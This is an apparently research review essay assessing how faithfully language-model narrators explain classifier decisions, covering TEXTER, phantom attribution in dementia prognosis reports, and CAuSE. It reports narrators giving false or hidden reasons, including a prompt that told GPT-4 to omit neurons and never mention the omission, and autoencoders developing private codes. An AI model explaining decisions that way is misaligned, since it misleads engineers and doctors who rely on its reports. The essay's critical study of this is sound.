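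Comparing the sentence with the table would reveal only that the crew was invented. Someone would have to look at the photograph to discover the nets, and would have to test the classifier to discover the importance of the gulls, for example by removing them from the photograph.

### Early versions

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) studied text classifiers, whose inputs are already words and need no captioner. They gave GPT-3.5 each word with its score, then compared its explanations with heat maps and with sentences built from fixed templates. Participants rated how easy each explanation was to understand and guessed which label the classifier had chosen. For film reviews, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 5.9 out of 7 for ease, against 4.7 for the templates and 4.4 for the heat maps. They also led to slightly more correct guesses than the heat maps (94%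 against 91%). For news articles, participants again found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest, but guessed correctly slightly less often than with heat maps (78% against 80%).

The explanations were less reliable than their ratings suggest. GPT-3.5 often skipped high-scoring words with no obvious connection to the label, and in one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of the film reviews, apparently because "negative" was also a label.

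Newer systems that put attribution scores into words still add false reasons. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models use Shapley values to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. The language models made plausible but false statements in response to certain facts about an applicant. When the prompt included attributes such as sex or race, they also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, although the classifiers had not used those attributes.

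With images, the system must first name the highlighted regions. *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2023) cut out each bright region of a heat map and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose a name for it. A template combined the name with the region's position, size and colours, and ChatGPT answered questions about the result. CLIP labelled a go-kart and its driver a "car", and two identical objects a "kite" and a "bird". Tursun and colleagues corrected these captions by hand before passing them to ChatGPT, and reported only a few examples. Giving the heat map directly to a language model doesn't solve this either. *Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) gave GPT-4 a map of where people had looked at a bird, and GPT-4 mistook the belly or breast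 for the head.

A caption can correctly describe what a region shows without describing what the classifier detected there. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) therefore starts from the classifier's neurons. The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation to choose the ten neurons that contributed most to a label. It describes each neuron by captioning the training images that activate it most strongly, and records where in the input image it was active. GPT-4 then turns these descriptions and locations into a paragraph.

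In a test of the explanations, people read an explanation and picked up to five matching neurons from a list of descriptions. Switching those neurons off changed the classifier's label in 66% of cases, against about 20% for explanations from two older systems. The test does intervene on the classifier, but the comparison favours the new method because its explanations use the same phrases as the list, so people could often find the right neurons just by matching words.

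The narration matched the list fairly well. Human checkers found added information in 8% of GPT-4's texts and 46% of Llama 3's. However, the prompt included instructions to omit neurons that did not fit the label and never to mention the omission. Its example was a neuron for animal heads and the label "dentist". If a classifier did recognise dentists by animal heads, perhaps from posters in children's clinics, the explanation would hide this from an engineer who needs to know it.

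### Translating only the features behind a decision

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025; CVPR 2026) introduces TEXTER, which also starts inside the classifier. It selects short phrases from a list, so it needs no human explanations for training and no narrator to write sentences. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, also selects phrases, but it compares them with everything the classifier encodes about a photograph. For a cat on a sofa, it returned "cushions". TEXTER first tries to isolate the features that produced the label "cat", and it returned "whisker spots".

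The method starts with the classifier's features, a list of numbers it computes from a photograph. A single number often mixes several visual patterns, so a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder converts the list into one eight times as long, in which at most 10% of the entries are nonzero. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original list from the longer one, and this training tends to give each entry a clearer meaning.

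TEXTER then uses integrated gradients to score how much each entry $z_j$ contributed to the label $c$:

$$s_j=(z_j-z'_j)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\big(z'+\frac{m}{M}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_j}$$

$F_c$ is the classifier's score for the label, $z'$ is a list of zeros, and $M$ is 100. The formula raises all the entries from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, averages how sensitive the score is to entry $j$ over these steps, and multiplies this average by the entry's value. An entry of 2.0 with an average sensitivity of 0.5 gets an attribution score of 1.0. Averaging reduces the saturation problem that affects Grad-CAM, which measures sensitivity only at the actual values.

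TEXTER keeps the six entries with the highest scores and generates a new picture, the concept image, that makes the sum of those entries as large as possible. The generator keeps the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail fixed to keep it close to a natural image. The original photograph affects the concept image only through the choice of the six entries.

Next, TEXTER translates the classifier's features for the concept image into words. A simple linear mapping $h$, trained on a fifth of the classifier's training images, converts these features into the form that CLIP uses. TEXTER can then compare the concept image $x_{\text{con}}$ with a candidate phrase $t$ by their cosine similarity:

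$$\cos\big(h(f(x_{\text{con}})),\,E_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

Here $f$ computes the classifier's features and $E_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's text encoder. The user sees the three most similar phrases. There are 130 candidates for each label. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 of them from the label alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images, wrote the other 30 from the label and the photograph.

### Testing TEXTER

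Yamauchi and colleagues tested three convolutional networks and two transformers, all of them classifiers. They first checked whether each classifier gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph. The two transformers did so for only 11% and 8% of 1,000 photographs without the autoencoder, and for 99% and 89% with it. The autoencoder lowered the rate for the convolutional networks, with the largest drop, from 79% to 48%, for DINO ResNet-50.

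A concept image that gets a different label is a poor basis for explaining the original label. But getting the same label is weaker evidence than it seems, because TEXTER builds the image to activate entries that raise the score for that label. The image could keep the label while exaggerating a feature that contributed little to the original decision.

The second test measured how well the phrases matched the concept images. TEXTER did better than both Text-To-Concept and phrases drawn at random from the same list, for every classifier and on every measure. This was expected, because TEXTER chooses phrases for their similarity to the concept image. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept did better throughout, which they had also expected because it describes the whole photograph. Neither comparison shows what the classifier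 relied on.

In the most relevant test, reported in the appendix, a separate model called CLIPSeg marked the part of the photograph that matched each phrase. Yamauchi and colleagues then ran insertion and deletion tests on the marked parts, starting each insertion from a blank image. Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores for deletion.

| Classifier | Insertion: random | Insertion: Text-To-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random | Deletion: Text-To-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
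|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

TEXTER did best in all ten comparisons, which is evidence in its favour because the test changes what the classifier receives. But it beat random phrases by at most 0.05, and in one case by less than 0.01. Many of the photographs showed several objects, and the list contained phrases for every label the classifier had assigned. TEXTER may have gained much of its lead by choosing phrases about the right object, such as "hair" for a person standing beside a car. The test can hardly show whether the classifier used the person's hair or face. Yamauchi and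 colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "cat body" and "striped pattern" would mark nearly the same region.

The list also limits what TEXTER can report. TEXTER needs no human explanations, but two other models determine which reasons are available. When one classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier had taken twigs in the background for limbs. Their guess is reasonable, but antennae would appear on almost any list of phrases about stick insects. Removing the twigs and running the classifier again would have tested the guess.

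### Scores for tests that never took place

In medicine, a narrator may have to describe a prediction made without part of the input. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model uses six kinds of information: demographics, cognitive tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid and a genetic test. Many patients never have the more expensive tests.

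Kamalov used complete records from 307 people, 91 of whom developed dementia. He hid every possible combination of the last four tests and computed Shapley values for the six kinds of information each time. A missing test gives the model no information about the patient, so it should receive no credit. Kamalov calls any credit it does receive phantom attribution, and measures it as a share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. If cognition scores +0.20, spinal fluid +0.05, MRI −0.05 and a missing amyloid scan +0.10, with zero for the rest, the phantom share is 0.10 out of 0.40, or 25%.

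He compared five ways of handling missing tests. The Shapley values also depend on the reference prediction from which the calculation starts, and he tried two such predictions.

| Treatment of a missing test | Phantom share, average values as reference | Phantom share, sample of patients as reference |
|---|---|---|
| fill in the average value | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| average over 20 estimates from the other information | 20.7% | 22.6% |
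| fill in the average and flag it as missing | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| use a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| leave the test out of the input | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row is an artefact of filling in the average, which makes the missing test identical to the reference and leaves no difference to credit to it. With the other reference, missing tests received at least a ninth of the total credit under every treatment, and between 28% and 45% when all four tests were missing. Prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was similar for all five treatments and only slightly lower than with complete data.

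Kamalov suggests that some of this credit may be legitimate, because the absence of a test can be informative. For example, a doctor may not order a scan for a patient who seems well. That explanation seems less likely in his experiment, because he hid the tests himself, regardless of the patient's condition.

### Checking a report claim by claim

For the narration study, Kamalov had four language models write short reports for a doctor about 40 of the 307 people. Three were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model wrote about each person under every combination of 16 sets of available tests, five treatments of missing data and four kinds of instructions, which produced 51,200 reports.

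The simplest instructions included the scores and a list of the available information, but no statement that anything was missing. The second kind listed the missing tests. The third also required a template with a field for the likely effect of obtaining each missing test. The fourth added a checker that returned any failed claim to the narrator with the reason it failed, for up to three rounds.

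Another language model split each report into single claims, and fixed rules compared most of them with the scores. For claims about what a missing test would add, Kamalov could restore the hidden result from the complete records, rerun the prediction model and see whether the predicted risk moved by at least 0.10. The table applies these checks to four sentences about the invented patient above and assumes that the real amyloid scan would lower the predicted risk from 0.55 to 0.38.

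| Sentence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor memory scores raise the risk." | the score for cognition is +0.20 | correct |
| "The MRI scan raises it further." | the score for MRI is −0.05 | wrong direction |
| "The amyloid scan supports this." | the patient had no amyloid scan | phantom evidence |
| "An amyloid scan would not change the assessment." | restoring it moves the risk by 0.17 | wrong |

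Naming the missing tests reduced phantom evidence in the Qwen models' reports from 2.1% to 0.1% of the claims that mentioned a test or other information. The other results were more mixed.

| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged: Qwen | Sonnet | Directions correct: Qwen | Sonnet | Claims about missing tests correct: Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores only | 48% | 90% | 87% | 99.9% | 39% | 17% |
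| missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 88% | 99.9% | 27% | 6% |
| template | 85% | 95% | 86% | 100% | 41% | 82% |
| template and checker | 84% | 95% | 88% | 100% | 69% | 99.9% |

The narrators did badly on the value of missing tests because their input didn't show how the prediction model would respond to a new result. They had to guess, and the Qwen models and Sonnet 5.5 tended to guess in opposite directions. The Qwen models wrote that a test would change the assessment in 71% of such claims, though it did so in 26% of those cases. Sonnet 5.5 wrote that a test would not change the assessment in 76% of its claims. It was usually right across all its reports, because only 17% of the restored tests made a difference. Its low scores in the first two rows come from a few hundred claims.

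The 99.9% in the last row shows mainly that Sonnet 5.5 can correct a sentence once told what is wrong with it, because the same comparison produced both the feedback and the final score. The feedback also depended on hidden results that a doctor would not have. Kamalov recommends either leaving such sentences out or generating them by running the prediction model on hypothetical values. A sentence could then give the predicted risk after a positive scan and after a negative one.

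### Errors that the checker missed

The automatic checks failed on direction claims. Claude Fable 5.1 annotated 50 of the Qwen models' reports, and a doctor confirmed every annotation. Of these reports, 27 gave a wrong direction or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex, and the automatic checks flagged none of them. The checks had trouble finding direction claims because reports often give the direction in a heading, such as "Factors increasing risk", above a list.

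Kamalov therefore had two stronger language models judge a sample of the reports, and the table's figures for direction come from them. In the Qwen reports, the judges found 8,615 direction claims, while the automatic system had found 120 claims about direction or ranking. The checker had made direction claims almost perfectly accurate by the automatic measure, but it made no clear difference by the judges' measure, which overturned one of the study's conclusions. Accuracy depended much more on the narrator's size, rising from 74% for the smallest Qwen model to 92% for the largest when both used the template.

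The judges' accuracy is uncertain. Kamalov calibrated them on 24 reports annotated by Fable 5.1, which was also one of the judges. A doctor who confirms an existing annotation may miss errors that an independent reader would catch. Anthropic makes both judges and Sonnet 5.5, the narrator to which they gave nearly perfect marks.

The annotation also revealed an error Kamalov had not anticipated. At least 3% of the Qwen reports on complete records described available information as missing. This happened most often when the narrator was instructed to name missing tests, and never with the template, which had a field that could be marked "none".

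Errors in the scores also carried over into the reports. Kamalov found that each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that a claim would cite a missing test as evidence. One unit is the full range, from 0% phantom attribution to 100%. If the same relationship holds across that range, a more realistic rise from 10% to 30% would increase the odds by about 15%.

### Accurate narration of inaccurate scores

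Some systems now build such checks into the writing process. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes one that extracts the rank, sign and value a text gives for each feature, compares them with the table of scores and sends any errors back for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the texts, three rounds reduced the number with errors by 90%.

He and Martens note that this kind of measure assumes the scores are faithful to the model. Feldhus and colleagues also treat the scores' faithfulness as a separate question. In the fishing boat example, revising the sentence would remove the mention of the crew but keep the "rope" as the main reason, because the table ranks it first. The corrected sentence would match the table but still omit the gulls.

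Kamalov's two references show that the same report can pass the check with one reference and fail with the other, even when the patient, the prediction model and its output are the same. Suppose the model fills in the average value for a missing amyloid scan. If the reference is the average values, the scan's score is zero, and a report that gives the scan no influence passes. If the reference is a sample of patients, the scan's score can be substantial, in which case the same report fails.

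## CAuSE: an explainer trained to imitate a classifier's internal behaviour

CAuSE, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues published in December 2025, gives a language model the classifier's internal representation instead of attribution scores. The model writes sentences explaining the decisions of frozen classifiers that take an image and text together, such as a photograph and a question. It is trained to respond as the classifier does when the same activations are changed in both. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this makes the explanations reflect what caused the classifier's decisions.

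### From a photograph to a sentence

In one of their examples, the question is "Is a storm going on?" and the photograph is black and white. The explanation comes about in six steps:

1. The classifier's encoder, $E$, turns the photograph and the question into a list of numbers, the representation.
2. The classifier's final layers, $C_1$, turn the representation into a probability for each possible answer. "Yes" comes out highest.
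3. A projection, $\psi$, converts the same representation into the form that GPT-2, a small language model, uses for words. GPT-2 receives it as its first token.
4. GPT-2, written $\phi$, produces the sentence "yes because it is black and white".
5. An aggregator, $A$, combines GPT-2's outputs into a new representation.
6. A copy of the final layers, $C_2$, turns the new representation into a probability for each answer.

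The classifier computes $C_1(E(x))$ and the explainer computes $C_2(F(E(x)))$, where $x$ is the input and $F$ stands for steps 3 to 5. Training keeps the classifier fixed and updates the explainer using four loss terms.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ (language) | writing the classifier's label and a reason like the one in the training data |
| $\mathcal{L}_{TS}$ (teacher–student) | giving the same output as the classifier on ordinary inputs |
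| $\mathcal{L}_{IIT}$ (interchange intervention training) | giving the same output as the classifier after the same change to the activations of $C_1$ and $C_2$ |
| $R_{match}$ (matching) | keeping $C_2$ identical to $C_1$ |

For two of the three datasets, VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, people wrote the reasons used in training. The VQA-X annotators justified the correct answer without seeing a model's output. In e-SNLI-VE, the classifier decides whether a photograph entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In the third dataset, Hateful Memes, the classifier labels memes as offensive or not, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons from a caption, the meme's text and a list of things detected in the image. When the classifier was wrong, CAuSE learned to reproduce its label but received no reason for it.

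### Swapping activations between two runs

Two systems can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and still compute them differently. An interchange intervention tests for such differences by running a system on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks it starts by adding the first two. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations that might hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned this test into a training objective, which CAuSE adopts.

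Such tests check for causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to neural networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines a simple model as an abstraction of a detailed one, under a chosen matching of their parts, if every intervention on the detailed model has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the simple one. Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses accuracy on interchange interventions to measure how closely they do.

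CAuSE applies the same interchange to $C_1$ and $C_2$ and penalises any difference between their outputs. In an invented example, the interchange replaces some of the activations for the storm photograph with activations from a beach photograph.

| Run | $C_1$: yes / no | $C_2$: yes / no | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm photograph, unchanged | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0 |
| storm photograph with some beach activations | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.184 |

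The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

$$\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}=0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.60}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.40}\approx 0.184$$

The unchanged photograph gives no hint of a mismatch, but the exchange reveals one. (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use base-10 logarithms in their own toy example, so their divergences of 0.0307 and 0.0361 correspond to 0.071 and 0.083 in the natural logarithms used here.)

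Each round of training exchanges a random fifth of the neurons. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 111 rounds give a 99.999% probability that all 557,440 neurons are exchanged at least once. But causal abstraction concerns every combination of neurons and inputs, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of these combinations.

Interchange interventions are most informative when the simple model has named parts, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", because a match then shows what part of the network does. CAuSE instead matches a classifier to a near-copy of itself placed behind a language model. No part of the copy is labelled "black and white", so even a perfect match would not give a reason for the classifier's output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) similarly warns that the mapping between a network and an algorithm may be too entangled to reveal much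 about the network's behaviour.

### The theorem and its conditions

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier if $C_2$ is identical to $C_1$ and $F$ returns the encoder's representation unchanged. The explainer's output is then the classifier's own:

$$C_2(F(E(x)))=C_2(E(x))=C_1(E(x))$$

The proof also assumes that no two inputs share a representation.

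A separate lemma is meant to show that interchange training makes $F$ return the representation unchanged. Its proof covers only an idealised representation of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and has a gap even there. The proof considers the case where both inputs are the same, so the exchange changes nothing, and concludes that equal outputs require equal representations. That conclusion fails if $C_1$ computes its scores for the two labels as $2(p+q)$ and $p+q$. The representations (2, 1) and (1, 2) then both give scores of 6 and 3, so $F$ could turn one into the other without affecting the output. Exchanging single numbers between different inputs would expose this error, but not an $F$ that always adds 1 to $p$ and subtracts 1 from $q$.

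According to the theorem, the copied classifier would agree with the original on every input if both conditions held. On VQA-X, however, the explainer's labels matched the classifier's with an F1 score (a measure of agreement, at most 100%) of 61% to 88%, depending on the classifier. Either the conditions did not both hold, or GPT-2 sometimes wrote a label that differed from the output of $C_2$, a mismatch the theorem does not cover.

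### Whether the words carry the reason

The larger problem is that the theorem concerns representations and labels, not sentences. Only one of the four training terms, $\mathcal{L}_\phi$, compares GPT-2's words with a target, and people or GPT-4o wrote that target without information about how the classifier worked. The other three compare the outputs or weights of the two classifiers.

GPT-2 receives the encoder's representation before it writes anything. At each step it produces a long list of numbers and picks one word from it, and those numbers can carry much more information than the word. $F$ could therefore return the representation unchanged while the sentence states almost any reason. The causal terms alter GPT-2's weights and so can change what it writes, but they do not reward true reasons over false ones.

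CAuSE can match a classifier's label but give a reason that doesn't fit it, as in one of the paper's failure cases. The classifier labelled a photograph of a juggler as entailing the sentence "A juggler is performing outdoors". CAuSE gave the same label, but its reason was that a man was running along a track and jumping over a hurdle.

A direct check would hold the encoder's representation fixed, make GPT-2 write "dark clouds" instead of "black and white", and measure how much the aggregator's output changes. If it hardly changes, the explainer's label depends little on the stated reason.

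Research on a stricter design suggests that even a large change wouldn't be conclusive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the description only has to identify the activation, which it can do while being wrong about the activation's role. In the storm example, "black and white" could help to rebuild the representation because the encoder recorded that the photograph has no colour, even if the final layers ignore that fact.

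*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a released pair of these models by changing one claim at a time in the descriptions. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference to them. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain. In synthetic tasks where Dingeto knew the facts, all five pairs with standard training developed private codes, meaning false statements that the second model relied on to rebuild the activation.

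However, Šekrst and Geld report that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text, deleting a true claim harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one. This is some evidence that true claims help rebuilding more, but those claims were about what the input contained, not how the model used it.

### From inserted words to altered vectors

An earlier test for text does examine the stated reason. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) search for a word or short phrase that changes a model's prediction when inserted into the input. If the explanation of the new prediction doesn't mention the inserted text, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

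In one example, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and classified the relationship as neutral. When the sentence ended "in a blue suit", the model changed its answer to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of model on three datasets, using random insertions and a trained editing model. They found unfaithful explanations for 31% to 59% of the examples. The test covers only predictions that an insertion can change, and a better search might find more failures, so these figures don't estimate overall unfaithfulness. An inserted word can also change a prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to something else in the sentence. In that case, an explanation that omits the word might be accurate.

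Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether tests of this kind measure faithfulness or only whether a model is consistent with itself. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still used the test, with GPT writing 20 insertions for each example.

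Bandyopadhyay and colleagues adapted the idea to images and text in a metric called Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR). For each test example, it works as follows:

1. Find the nearest other test example to which the classifier gives a different label.
2. Search for a change to the first example's encoder representation that makes $C_1$ give this new label.
3. Pass the altered representation to the explainer and record its label.
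4. Across all examples, compute the F1 score between the classifier's new labels and the explainer's.

They do not simply give the explainer the nearest example, because any good imitation of the classifier would then score well.

They had two objections to the earlier test. The first was that the inserted word might not change the prediction, but the original version by Atanasova and colleagues counts only insertions that do. The second was that images have no clear equivalent of inserting a word. This is a real difficulty, but it can be overcome. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) use generators to search for edited images and texts that change a multimodal classifier's prediction, using only the classifier's scores.

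In the earlier test, a tester can look for an inserted word such as "blue" in the explanation. CCMR loses this feature, the test's most useful, because it changes a long list of numbers and leaves no particular word to look for. It checks only the explainer's label, so the explanation could give the same false reason before and after the change without affecting the score.

The altered representation may also not correspond to any possible photograph and question. The theorem covers only representations that the encoder can produce from some input, so its guarantee may not apply to the cases that CCMR tests. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues recognise that unfamiliar representations can stop GPT-2 from writing any recognisable label. They therefore also report the share of cases with a recognisable label, and combine it with CCMR in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

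$$\text{composite}=\frac{2\times\text{CCMR}\times\text{share}}{\text{CCMR}+\text{share}}$$

### Results for the labels

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested CAuSE on four classifiers and compared it with versions trained on fewer terms. The table gives composite scores out of 100, recalculated from their parts.

| Dataset | Classifier | $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only | $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ and $\mathcal{L}_{TS}$ | All four terms |
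|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| Hateful Memes | VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| Hateful Memes | FLAVA | 4.4 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Hateful Memes | Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| e-SNLI-VE | CLIP+MFB | 29.0 | 41.3 | 76.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE | VisualBERT | 59.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE | FLAVA | 63.2 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| e-SNLI-VE | Qwen-VL | 77.9 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
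| VQA-X | CLIP+MFB | 59.1 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| VQA-X | VisualBERT | 11.4 | 9.9 | 40.2 |
| VQA-X | FLAVA | 41.5 | 29.0 | 44.9 |
| VQA-X | Qwen-VL | 18.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |

The published figure for CLIP+MFB on e-SNLI-VE with $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only is 42.90, but its components (79.89 and 17.72) give 29.0. The correction does not change which version ranks first.

The full method scored highest in ten of the twelve comparisons. It was 20 points behind with FLAVA on Hateful Memes and 5 points behind with VisualBERT on e-SNLI-VE. Three of its leads were below 1.5 points. All the runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear whether leads that small would hold with a different seed.

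Two of the three largest gains came entirely from the explainer writing recognisable labels more often. For CLIP+MFB on Hateful Memes, the explainer trained on $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ alone wrote a recognisable label in 10.2% of cases, and its CCMR on those was 83.0. The full method wrote one in 50.1% of cases, but its CCMR fell to 55.4. The same happened with CLIP+MFB on e-SNLI-VE. Writing usable labels more often is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the explainer follows the classifier more closely in the cases where it writes one.

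The full method's CCMR scores on Hateful Memes are modest, between 48 and 55. The dataset has only two labels, so the altered representation always has the opposite label to the original. A score near 50 therefore suggests that the explainer followed the change only about half the time.

Agreement on ordinary inputs is even weaker evidence of access to the classifier's internal behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA and PaLiGemma, two models that take images and text, to imitate the classifier without access to its representation. Both did much worse than CAuSE on e-SNLI-VE, but on VQA-X they reached an F1 score of 94%, higher than CAuSE's for any of the four classifiers.

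### Faithfulness against plausibility

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the causal terms make explanations more faithful but less plausible, meaning less like human ones. They measure faithfulness by agreement on labels and plausibility by similarity to the reference sentences. The table shows BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and classifier | Composite: $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only | Composite: all terms | BLEU-4: $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only | BLEU-4: all terms |
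|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 52.6 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| e-SNLI-VE, CLIP+MFB | 29.0 | 76.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| VQA-X, VisualBERT | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| VQA-X, FLAVA | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Only the VisualBERT row on VQA-X fits the idea of a trade-off. For CLIP+MFB, the composite rose sharply while similarity barely fell. For FLAVA, similarity collapsed while the composite rose by three points, and agreement with the classifier on ordinary inputs fell from 97% to 80%.

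A drop in similarity could mean that the sentences reflect human reasons less and the classifier's reasons more, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that GPT-2 writes worse sentences when it is trained to do more. Some of the paper's examples have garbled grammar, such as "This answer bathroom is a bathroom because A toilet sits along the back wall."

Two annotators rated a random sample of 150 explanations from CAuSE and the version trained on $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ alone, with Qwen-VL as the classifier. They saw the input and the predicted label but not the reference explanation. "Relatedness" measured how coherently the explanation justified the label. Both scales ran from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

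| Dataset | Relatedness: $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only | Relatedness: CAuSE | Fluency: $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ only | Fluency: CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 2.10 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 2.87 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 2.91 |
| VQA-X | 1.90 | 2.53 | 3.05 | 2.55 |

CAuSE scored clearly higher on relatedness only for VQA-X, and was less fluent on all three datasets. These ratings measure a kind of plausibility, because the annotators could not see what the classifier had used to make its predictions.

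Only one evaluation compared the stated reasons with evidence about the classifier, and it used LIME. A multimodal language model received the label and the words and image regions that LIME identified as most influential for VisualBERT, then ranked explanations from the three versions. CAuSE scored highest on every dataset by a small margin, with 1.08, 1.15 and 1.01 out of 2, against 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87 for the runner-up. The rankings depended on both the reason and the label, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead came from better reasons.

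### Testing "yes because it is black and white"

For the storm photograph, the version trained on $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ alone produced "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembles the human explanation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this sentence unfaithful because it leaves out the classifier's "yes". They call CAuSE's sentence faithful, and think it shows that the classifier may rely on the lack of colour instead of recognising storm clouds.

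They may be right about the shortcut, but the metrics provide no evidence for it. "Yes because of the dark clouds" would have matched the classifier's label just as well. GPT-2 might have mentioned black and white because the encoder recorded it, or because annotators had used the phrase to explain answers about other old photographs. The annotators rated the sentence highly for relatedness, but they did not know whether the shortcut was real either.

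Someone could test this by changing the colour in the photographs but not the weather. They could add realistic colour to the storm photograph, remove the colour from photographs of clear skies, and record the classifier's score for "yes" each time.

| Photograph | If the classifier relies on missing colour | If it relies on storm clouds |
|---|---|---|
| storm, black and white | high | high |
| storm, colour added | lower | high |
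| clear sky, in colour | low | low |
| clear sky, colour removed | higher | low |

Removing colour is the cleaner edit, because a simple calculation can do it while preserving every pixel's brightness. Adding colour requires someone to choose the colours, and a gloomy palette might itself suggest a storm. Either edit would need repeating on many photographs. The original classifier should also be run on them, because a change in CAuSE's sentence alone might show only that GPT-2 responds to colour.

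*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's earlier method of editing what an explanation cites, and applies it to 300 questions about images. The model's answer may stay the same after the edit if other evidence supports it, but its new explanation must not cite what is no longer in the image. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency. They also check that most of each edit falls on the cited object, which would not work for a property of the whole photograph, such as its colour. For the storm test, the check would instead need to be that shapes and brightness stayed the same.

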